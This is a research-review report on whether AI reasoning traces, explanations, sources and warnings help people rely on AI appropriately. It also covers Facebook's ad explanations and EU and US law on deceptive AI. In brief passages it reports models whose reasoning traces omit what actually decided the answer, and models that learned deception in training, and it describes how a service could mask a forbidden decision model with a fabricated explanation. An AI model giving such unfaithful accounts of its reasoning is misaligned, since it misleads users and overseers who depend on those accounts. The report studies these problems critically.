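A reasoning trace can look like a record of the model's work without being one, because developers train reasoning models mainly to get the final answer right. Training therefore favours text that leads to right answers, whether or not it describes the computation behind them. Palod and colleagues cite 2025 research that found correct traces and correct answers are only loosely correlated, and that a trace can lead to the right answer without making sense to a reader. A trace can also leave out what decided the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 seldom mentioned religion in loan decisions that depended on it.

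Users often assume that a model's explanation faithfully describes how it reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine of them took its ordinary explanations as more or less faithful, in some cases because the explanation included sources or went step by step. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed.

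OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. Even if the trace were faithful, the summary might leave out the step where the model went wrong.

### Judging answers to hard exam questions

Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who knew enough to follow an argument but not enough to solve most of the problems. DeepSeek R1, a model whose full trace is public, had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

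The design called for 25 people in each of five groups:

- Answer alone: no explanation.
- Trace: the full text that R1 had written before its answer.
- Summary: a shorter version of the trace, written by another model.
- One-sided argument: a case for the answer, which a different model wrote afterwards.
- Two-sided argument: a case for the answer and a case against it, also written afterwards.

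The researchers measured recall, accuracy and false trust. *Recall* is the share of right answers that people accepted. *Accuracy* is the share of all their judgements that were correct, and guessing would give 50%. *False trust* is the share of the answers they accepted that were wrong.

| What people saw | Recall | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
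| Trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided argument | 75.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

### How many wrong answers people accepted

None of these measures directly gives the share of *wrong* answers that people accepted, which matters most for over-reliance. But it follows from the first two. Half of the answers were right, and people judged a share *r* of them correctly, where *r* is recall. The other half were wrong. If people accepted a share *w* of these, they judged 1 − *w* correctly. Accuracy *a* is the average of the two:

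*a* = (*r* + 1 − *w*) / 2, so *w* = 1 + *r* − 2*a*

For traces, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone, 52% for summaries, 58% for one-sided arguments and 47% for two-sided ones. Palod and colleagues also report this share directly, and their figures are within about a point of these, including 54.0% with traces and 54.2% without any explanation.

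Traces therefore mainly made people accept more right answers (76% instead of 61%) and made little or no difference to how many wrong answers they accepted. This is a better result for traces than the paper's wording suggests. In the abstract, Palod and colleagues call both traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", and in the introduction they say that both significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But on the paper's own measure, false trust was highest for the answer alone. In a footnote, they suggest that people with limited knowledge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only an answer. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave people some useful information.

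The paper also describes two-sided arguments as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw only the answer, but the summaries had the same effect to a lesser degree.

People were equally accurate with traces and two-sided arguments, but they accepted more answers, both right and wrong, with traces. Which is better depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm an error does. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this experiment, they would judge about 73% of its answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments, because they would reject more right answers with two-sided arguments. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together might still prefer two-sided arguments, since wrongly accepting a "yes" could be much worse than wrongly doubting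 it.

### Which differences are secure

With about 25 people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance. The paper's appendix compares two-sided arguments with each of the other conditions, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. Two of the 12 comparisons on accuracy and acceptance are significant. With two-sided arguments, people judged more accurately than with the answer alone (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided arguments (p = 0.017).

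Even these results are not very secure. If the 12 comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce two or more significant results about 12% of the time. The appendix compares the conditions without the statistical model, and both confidence intervals include zero. For example, the gain in accuracy over the answer alone was 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

Palod and colleagues did not run a statistical test comparing traces with the answer alone. If every judgement were independent, a difference as large as theirs in how often people accepted right answers would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But each person judged four right answers, so the judgements are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker. For wrong answers, the same rough calculation gives a range from a 14-point fall in acceptance to a 14-point rise. The experiment therefore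 doesn't show that traces are as dangerous as the paper warns, though they could be.

The clearest result is that participants most often said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When asked after each problem whether the explanation had helped, they said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided ones and 57% of the traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have shown how R1 reached its answer. Participants' sense that these arguments helped them understand looks like another case of the illusion of understanding.

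Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, and their judgements were right more often when they found it unhelpful (67% against 56%). A confusing trace may have worked as a warning. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

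### What a case against the answer can do

The two-sided argument is the most promising explanation in this experiment because people accepted the fewest wrong answers with it. Unlike Lakkaraju and Bastani's proposal to let users question the model, it gives readers reasons for doubt that they might not think of themselves.

The weakness of two-sided explanations is that a model will argue against any answer, including a right one. In Palod and colleagues' example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed possible errors, such as leaving out a factor of one half, but did not show that R1 had made any of them. Readers who can't do the calculation can't tell whether such objections are valid, which may be why they rejected about a third of the right answers.

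Two-sided arguments may help some users more than others. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given time, accuracy was 64% with two-sided arguments and 47% with the answer alone. Among people who said they couldn't solve it, accuracy was slightly higher with reasoning traces (59%) than with two-sided arguments (57%). These groups are too small to support firm advice.

A system's owner who wanted unwarranted trust could write a strong case for the answer and a weak one against it. The explanation would look balanced, and users might trust it more because of that. Palod and colleagues used the same model for both sides and did not test this.

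### Reasoning from an AI that lacks a key fact

A larger experiment gives better evidence that visible reasoning can cause over-reliance. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers. They made 40 decisions each, first alone and then with a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and earned money for correct ones. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the last 20, participants also had a rating of the candidate's personality, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

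One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others saw either a brief or a longer version of its reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, first half | Agreed with the AI, second half | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Longer | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

People who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more, even when they had important information that it lacked. They also benefited less from that information. The longer reasoning was no more persuasive than the brief version.

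The size of the harm is less certain. Chen and colleagues found that showing the reasoning also made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was usually a good idea. Part of their smaller gain could therefore come from starting higher. The reasoning they saw was also a tidied version of the original, in which every line of thought ended at the AI's recommendation. A raw trace with false starts might have been less convincing.

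This need not contradict the exam experiment. High school graduates facing a hard integral had little knowledge of their own, so a trace could add to it. The hiring managers already had the most useful fact, and attending to the AI's reasoning drew their attention away from that fact.

### Explanations that gave bad scores more weight

In many decisions, people can partly follow an algorithm instead of fully accepting or rejecting its answer. For example, a manager who sees an algorithm's score for a job applicant may move their own rating part of the way towards it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people read six applicants' CVs, saw an algorithm's estimate of each applicant's suitability, and gave their own rating from 0 to 100. Three estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low.

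Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each qualification counted for or against the applicant. When a score was inaccurate, its chart was wrong too, so anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have caught the error. For example, one applicant had above-average grades and fluent English, but the chart showed both counting against them.

People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected the charts to help people notice that something was wrong. The charts made no clear difference to how closely people followed accurate scores. They also made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but people did not report trusting it more. Li and Yin's manipulated charts likewise changed people's decisions without changing their reported trust.

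The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between seeing charts and how far people moved from the bad scores. It also came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their main prediction had failed. People did notice the bad scores to some extent, moving an average of 27 points away from them, compared with 15 points from the accurate ones. Hunsicker and colleagues collected the data in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and tested simple charts, so the result may not apply to fluent written explanations.

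### Making people think first

If explanations fail because people don't examine them, one solution is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea, borrowed from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses can interrupt a doctor's first guess. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had less. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong.

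Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for it. The researchers analysed these three methods as a group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a decision, wait or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
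| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The delay reduced over-reliance, but most of it remained. On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had not seen the suggestion still did much better than people who had.

Overall performance did not improve either, which suggests that the delay also led people to under-rely on the AI. If they did better when the AI was wrong but no better in total, they must have done worse when it was right. Based on the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient on roughly 67% of questions with a delay and 72% without one. This calculation is approximate, and the difference could easily be chance.

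People also rated the delayed designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for immediate advice. They liked and trusted the delayed designs slightly less, though not significantly. Across all the designs, people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might therefore remove the features that prevent mistakes.

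The benefits also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement 2% of the time without a delay and 11% with one. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace, so the difference appeared only in the complete task.

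Persuasive text can also influence users who make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. All of Chen and colleagues' participants did this, and the reasoning still increased agreement.

### Sources and contradictions

Users can also check information outside the explanation. After the interviews, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided, and varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

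| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Explanations increased agreement with both, and adding an explanation to them removed most of the protection sources gave against wrong answers.

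When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources increased the time people took from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. People were also less satisfied with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. For right answers, they rated the quality of the response's justification at 4.5 out of 7 with sources alone and 6.0 with both.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people clicked more often. In the interviews, where a researcher was watching, people opened sources much more often.

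The sources were also much better than those AI search often provides. Kim and colleagues checked that every page was real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate. Li and Aral found that links raised trust and that one bad link barely lowered it, so links could do harm when the sources are poor.

Making an AI's sources easier to check may not change how much people rely on its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links individual claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the language model less when they used the interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. Several had little time to edit the AI's answers, which may be why they kept relying on them despite their doubts.

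Contradictions are another possible warning sign. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

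Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. But the contradictions in their study occurred naturally, in the explanations for only three questions, and those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Highlighting also wouldn't help users catch a wrong explanation that is consistent. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will get this warning less often, even when the answer is wrong.

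### Warnings and training

The cheapest remedy is to tell people to be careful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. One group got ordinary advice. The others got one of three changes:

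- a standard reminder to verify the information
- red and pink highlighting on words that the model had been less certain of when it produced them
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out.

The researchers compared how often people followed good advice with how often they followed bad advice. On the logic questions, only the reminder improved this ratio significantly. The highlighting and the unstated answers helped people resist bad advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice. With the jars, nothing improved the ratio. Unstated answers led people to reject more bad advice, but by the researchers' broadest definition of reliance, people also rejected more good advice.

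None of the changes significantly improved people's final answers. On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. People took significantly longer when the answers were unstated, and the highlighting lowered their opinion of the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice.

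Surprisingly, a standard reminder did better than more elaborate methods, but two logic questions are not enough to establish that it is better. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a message that appears every time. A reminder that works in a ten-minute study might therefore fail after a month.

Training could prepare people before they see any advice, but less evidence supports it. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which measures at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases. Anti-phishing courses are a closer parallel because they deal with deliberate deception, but they teach people to examine emails rather than explanations. Tests of training for AI users should include plenty of right answers to show whether people have learned to spot errors or have only become more suspicious,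 since either change would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers.

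## Facebook's ad explanations and the law on manipulative design

Facebook has explained its ads to users since 2014. Users can click "Why am I seeing this?" on an ad to read a short answer. Researchers wrote or commissioned most of the explanations in the experiments, but these came from Facebook, which benefits from its users' trust, and users had nothing to check them against. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues checked Facebook's explanations by becoming advertisers themselves.

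### How the audit worked

Advertisers on Facebook could choose their audience by age, gender, location and attributes such as an interest in electronic music. They could require several attributes at once, or upload a list of people's contact details. The explanation users saw usually had two parts. The first gave one reason as a fact, such as the advertiser wanting to reach people interested in electronic music. The second began "There may be other reasons" and mentioned age, gender and location.

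The researchers asked co-workers and relatives to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook and the explanations for them. It collected 26,173 ads from 35 people. The researchers couldn't tell from these records whether the explanations were accurate, because only Facebook and the advertisers knew the real targeting. So they bought their own ads, for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, and aimed them at the same people. They ran 135 campaigns, 96 of which reached at least one participant, and compared each explanation with the targeting settings they had chosen.

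The explanations were incomplete. In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three specific attributes, but every explanation mentioned only one. When two attributes were of the same kind, such as two interests, Facebook showed the more common one in all 52 explanations. The explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) mentioned only video games. When the attributes were of different kinds, Facebook showed demographic ones first, then interests, then the contact list, and behaviour last. Andreou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often found behavioural attributes more sensitive than demographic ones.

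Some attributes came from data brokers, companies that collect information such as people's income and credit card use. In these cases, the explanation included the broker's name but not the attribute.

Some explanations were also misleading. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, but every explanation suggested that they might want to reach people in the place where the user was. The explanations were not strictly false, because they used the word "may".

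### A true reason that hides a revealing one

In *Targeted Advertising on Social Media*, Speicher, Grigic-Hlaca and colleagues (2017) give the example of an ad aimed at people who were both "millennials" and "expats". The explanation mentioned only millennials. This fits the order the audit found, since Facebook classed generation as a demographic attribute and living abroad as a behaviour.

Suppose that 100,000 people in a city use Facebook, including 30,000 millennials and 2,000 expats, and that the ad goes to the 800 who are both. It reaches fewer than 3% of the millennials but 40% of the expats, so being an expat is a much better predictor of who gets the ad. If the ad is for an expensive loan, a recent immigrant who reads the explanation will think the lender is interested in their age and won't learn that it is looking for immigrants.

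Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could deliberately keep a sensitive attribute out of the explanation by adding a very common one. One reason can be enough for users who only want to stop an ad, because if the ad requires two interests, removing either from their profile should take them out of the audience. But they cannot tell from one reason whether an advertiser is discriminating.

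### What the audit shows about intent, and what Meta has changed

The audit shows what the explanations left out, but not why Facebook left it out. Facebook might have shown the most common attribute to make its targeting look harmless, or because that seemed the easiest reason to understand. Andreou and colleagues write that they don't believe Facebook intentionally misled people. In Quartz's *Why am I seeing this ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete*, a Facebook product manager said that users had consistently preferred to see a few reasons.

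The audit also didn't measure whether the explanations made anyone trust Facebook or its advertisers more. The small number of participants matters less, because a single counterexample proves that an explanation can be incomplete. With so few participants, though, the audit can't show how often ordinary ads had misleading explanations.

Facebook has changed the feature several times. In 2018 it stopped offering advertisers data from brokers and told Quartz that it was working on the location problem. In 2019 it began to show more of the interests and categories behind each ad. In 2023 Meta, its parent company, added topics from people's activity on and off its apps, although Gizmodo reported that the explanations were still vague about exactly what data Meta held.

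Meta has also changed the targeting itself, and its models can now choose who sees an ad without the advertiser specifying a detailed audience. *Why am I still seeing this* (2024) tested the explanations after this change and found that most of those for local ads didn't mention location. So the explanations may have gone from mentioning locations that advertisers hadn't chosen to leaving out locations that mattered. The paper also found that clicking "See less" on a topic did not significantly reduce the number of ads about it.

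These explanations are hard to write even for a company that wants to be honest. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on the problem at Meta, describe models that make unintuitive connections between people's activity and ads. Their system had one or two seconds to explain those connections in a way a person could understand.

### Why users can't verify a single explanation

Andreou and colleagues could check Facebook's explanations because they had chosen the targeting. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that someone who only receives a decision can't do this. They compare an online service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but tells them it was for another reason, such as their shoes.

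Suppose the service's real model *C* uses both acceptable facts about a person, *a*, and forbidden ones, *f*. The service can hide this in three steps:

1. It makes its real decision, *y* = *C*(*a*, *f*).
2. It makes up a second model, *C*′, that uses only the acceptable facts and gives the same decision for this person, so that *C*′(*a*) = *y*.
3. It sends the person the decision with an explanation of *C*′.

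The person can check that the explanation fits the facts about them and leads to the decision they received, but the false explanation passes both tests. A suitable *C*′ always exists because it only has to output the right decision for one person. Half of all possible yes-or-no models that use only *a* would work, since each model that outputs yes for this person has an exact opposite that outputs no. A dishonest company therefore has more freedom than in the bail study, where a single explanation had to match the model for nearly everyone.

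People can catch the company by comparing explanations. Suppose a lender tells Anna, who is 62, that it refused her because of her overdraft, but lends to Ben, who is 49 and has the same overdraft. If the other acceptable facts about them also match, a forbidden one must have made the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. In practice, Anna and Ben would also need to know which facts the lender used, and that it had not changed its model between their applications.

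Such pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk from 1,000 German bank customers' records. They then gave each test customer other customers' values for four facts that they treated as forbidden: employment, age, sex and marital status, and being a foreigner. Changing all four altered the decision only 4.25% of the time. If each comparison has a 4.25% chance of revealing the problem, the number *n* needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair is:

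(1 − 0.0425)^*n* = 0.01, so *n* ≈ 106

Changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27% of decisions, which raises the number to about 1,700. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those are for 99.9% confidence.) An applicant can't submit 1,700 loan applications, and a company can block anyone who tries. Failing to find a pair also doesn't prove the company is honest.

Facebook's wording makes its explanations even harder to disprove this way. Giving an interest as "one reason" someone sees an ad does not imply that everyone with that interest will see it, so a video game fan who never gets the ad doesn't contradict the explanation.

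### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

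Facebook and a hypothetical lender illustrate how the ban would apply. The lender's AI offers Maria a five-year loan of €10,000 at 14% interest, and its app tells her that the rate reflects her income and repayment record. This is true, but the model has also added five percentage points because of her postcode. Another lender would have charged her 9%. The explanation reassures her, so she doesn't look elsewhere and pays about €1,500 more than she needed to.

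*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describes a deceptive technique as one involving false or misleading information that deceives people and influences their behaviour, or aims to. Nobody has to intend the deception, since a system can learn it in training, as Wen and colleagues' models did. Facebook's statements about location and the lender's omission could both count as deceptive techniques. The Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead people through the way a company presents it. However, the ban applies only to AI systems, and a fixed rule for showing the most common attribute may not qualify as one.

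**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must be at least likely to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The audit didn't study what Facebook's users did, so it provides no evidence on this point. An authority investigating the lender could test whether people turn down the loan more often when they know about the postcode. A survey showing that the explanation raised trust would be much weaker evidence, because several experiments found that trust and decisions can change separately.

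**Significant harm.** The harm can be financial, physical or psychological. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A misleading explanation of a holiday ad is very unlikely to qualify. The Act sets no threshold in euros, but Maria's €1,500 loss might qualify, especially if she is poor or the lender treats thousands of customers the same way. The explanation must also contribute to the harm. It would not have done so if no other lender would have accepted Maria, because she would have paid the same rate whatever the app told her.

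The lender's case is therefore arguable, and Facebook's 2018 explanations would probably fall outside the ban. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret these bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes. The ban could cover an advertiser who used AI to target vulnerable immigrants with ads for expensive loans, but the offence would be the targeting and not the explanation that hid it.

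### Rules for credit decisions

The AI Act also treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. This protects Maria only indirectly, through the lender's staff. The article doesn't require evidence that staff catch errors, and in the experiments many people who received warnings or had to pause still followed bad advice.

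Article 86 would help Maria more directly. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which would surely include a postcode that adds five points to an interest rate.

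Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and its Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
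| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including Article 5(1)(a) |
| 2 August 2025 | Most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the amendments |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The duty on automation bias therefore starts in December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the definition of high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether Maria could use it sooner. Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Since August 2026, banks have had to tell customers when they are using a chatbot, but Maria wouldn't learn from this why her loan is expensive.

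Data protection law may already help Maria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind significant automated decisions. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims these are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. This partly solves the bouncer problem, because a court can examine what the customer can't. But Maria has to suspect something before she asks, and the right may not apply if an employee made the real decision.

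### Facebook and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) fits Facebook's case better than the AI Act, because it has specific rules for online platforms and does not require significant harm. Article 26 requires platforms to tell users the main parameters that determined why they saw an ad. An explanation that mentioned only one of three required attributes would probably break this rule. The DSA did not exist at the time of the audit, so the 2018 explanations are not evidence of a breach.

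Very large platforms must also keep a public archive of their ads that lists the main parameters advertisers used to target or exclude groups of people. This lets outsiders look for discrimination without relying on the explanation each user sees.

Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It could apply to a misleading explanation, unless consumer or data protection law already covers the practice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the DSA, partly because of its blue checkmark. Anyone could pay for the mark without X meaningfully checking who they were, and the Commission found that this deceived users about which accounts were genuine. Regulators can therefore penalise a misleading sign of trustworthiness, although a checkmark conveys a simpler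 claim than an explanation.

The DSA's interface rules do not cover the lender's own app, since it isn't an online platform. Maria would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers misleading omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision and does not require significant harm. If a lender leaves out a large surcharge, the directive is probably a stronger basis for a case than Article 5. Breaching the directive might also weaken the lender's defence under the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that complying with other laws can help a company show that it has not broken the ban.

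### False claims about AI in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it does not need a special law on AI to do so. In September 2024 it announced five cases involving AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

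In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% on general text. Workado's claim is like the false descriptions in the sham AI experiments. An incomplete explanation is harder to prosecute because every statement in it may be true, so the FTC would have to show that the omission was misleading and important.

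The FTC has also become more cautious. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. US credit law provides a more specific protection for people who are refused loans, since lenders must tell them the main reasons. Maria got her loan, so this rule might not help her.

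### What the law covers

The table applies these laws to practices from the experiments as well as to Facebook and the lender.

| Practice | Most relevant law | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising 98% accuracy for a tool that tests at 53% | FTC rules, EU consumer law | Clearly covered |
| Inventing reasons when a customer asks about an automated credit decision | GDPR | Clearly covered in the EU |
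| A platform naming only one of several main reasons for an ad | DSA, Article 26 | Probably covered |
| A lender leaving out a large surcharge based on postcode | EU consumer law; AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Arguable, and harder under the AI Act |
| A fake feed slider | DSA, Article 25 | Arguable on a platform |
| An empty explanation that raises trust but changes no decision | None that clearly applies | Mostly left out |
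| A chatbot citing a poor source by mistake | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Usually left out |

The last row reflects the Commission's view that an AI system that produces false information incidentally may not be using a deceptive technique, especially if the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. A company that trained its chatbot to add unsupported citations because users liked them would have a weaker defence. The Act exempts scientific research, so researchers can still run experiments with manipulated explanations.

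### The case against wider rules

A ban on any design that gives users unwarranted trust could close these gaps, but it would be hard to apply. A court would need to know how much trust a system deserved, and researchers still disagree about how to measure this. The ban might also cover a confident tone, a friendly design or ordinary links, which raised trust only slightly in Li and Aral's experiment. The Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from Article 5 because advertising and honest advice also influence people.

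Stricter liability could also lead companies to explain less. A lender that gives no reasons can't mislead anyone about them, so where the law doesn't require an explanation, giving none would be safest. Requiring complete explanations would create other problems, because a list of every factor behind an ad would overwhelm most users, and a full account of a credit model could reveal trade secrets or help people game it.

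Some critics think the existing rules already go too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments allowed more time without fixing this. Slow progress on technical standards supports part of this complaint. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards that companies need to show that their high-risk systems comply.

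These are good arguments against a general ban on unwarranted trust, but they are weaker against requiring companies to be accurate about the main reasons for a decision. Checking their accuracy is the harder problem. Andreou and colleagues had to buy ads to learn what Facebook was omitting, and an ordinary borrower can't run 1,700 comparisons. An auditor with direct access to a lender's model could run them in minutes, and the lender wouldn't have to publish anything.

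## How these methods compare with social engineering

Social engineers deceive people to get money, access or information. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) warns that a company with data on its users' mental models and biases could design explanations that encourage unwarranted trust, much as a social engineer tricks people into giving up sensitive data. If the comparison holds, some of what security teams have learned about fraud should also apply to these explanations.

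### A con in a small shop

A scam described in Stajano and Wilson's *Understanding scam victims* (2009) clearly illustrates the usual stages of an attack. The paper draws on *The Real Hustle*, a BBC TV series in which Wilson and two colleagues tried common scams on unsuspecting people, filmed them with hidden cameras, and gave the money back. In one episode, a hustler took £60 from a small shop.

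- **Learning about the target.** She phoned the shop on a pretext and found out when the manager would be away.
- **A false identity.** She turned up during his absence, posing as a delivery driver with a parcel for him.
- **A request.** She had the shop assistant ring the manager, who told her he wanted the parcel. She then asked for £60 in cash on delivery.
- **Preventing verification.** The manager had already hung up. She went on talking into the dead phone as if he were approving the payment, so the assistant saw no need to ring him back.

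Another of their scams is closer to a misleading explanation. A man posing as a police officer gave a barman a pen that supposedly wrote in green on real banknotes and in grey on fakes, but it was an ordinary green marker. When an accomplice came in to change three counterfeit £20 notes, the barman tested each one and accepted them all. He trusted the pen because he trusted real detector pens. The law students in the bail study were in a similar position, because they also checked what they could using an explanation supplied by the people misleading them.

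### Principles of influence

The psychologist Robert Cialdini studied salespeople and in the 1980s set out six principles of influence. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have already agreed to (commitment), copy others (social proof), say yes to people they like (liking), defer to experts and officials (authority), and want what may soon run out (scarcity). Schneier on Security's *The Psychology of Being Scammed* (2009) describes how scammers use two of these principles. They make an offer look personal and urgent, which leaves victims less motivated to examine it. They also ask for small steps first, so that victims feel committed to sending more money.

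Stajano and Wilson started from frauds instead of sales and arrived at a similar list. They published a peer-reviewed version of their report in 2011. As Stajano and Wilson (2015) later summarised them, their seven principles are:

- Distraction: people miss what a hustler is doing while they concentrate on something that interests them.
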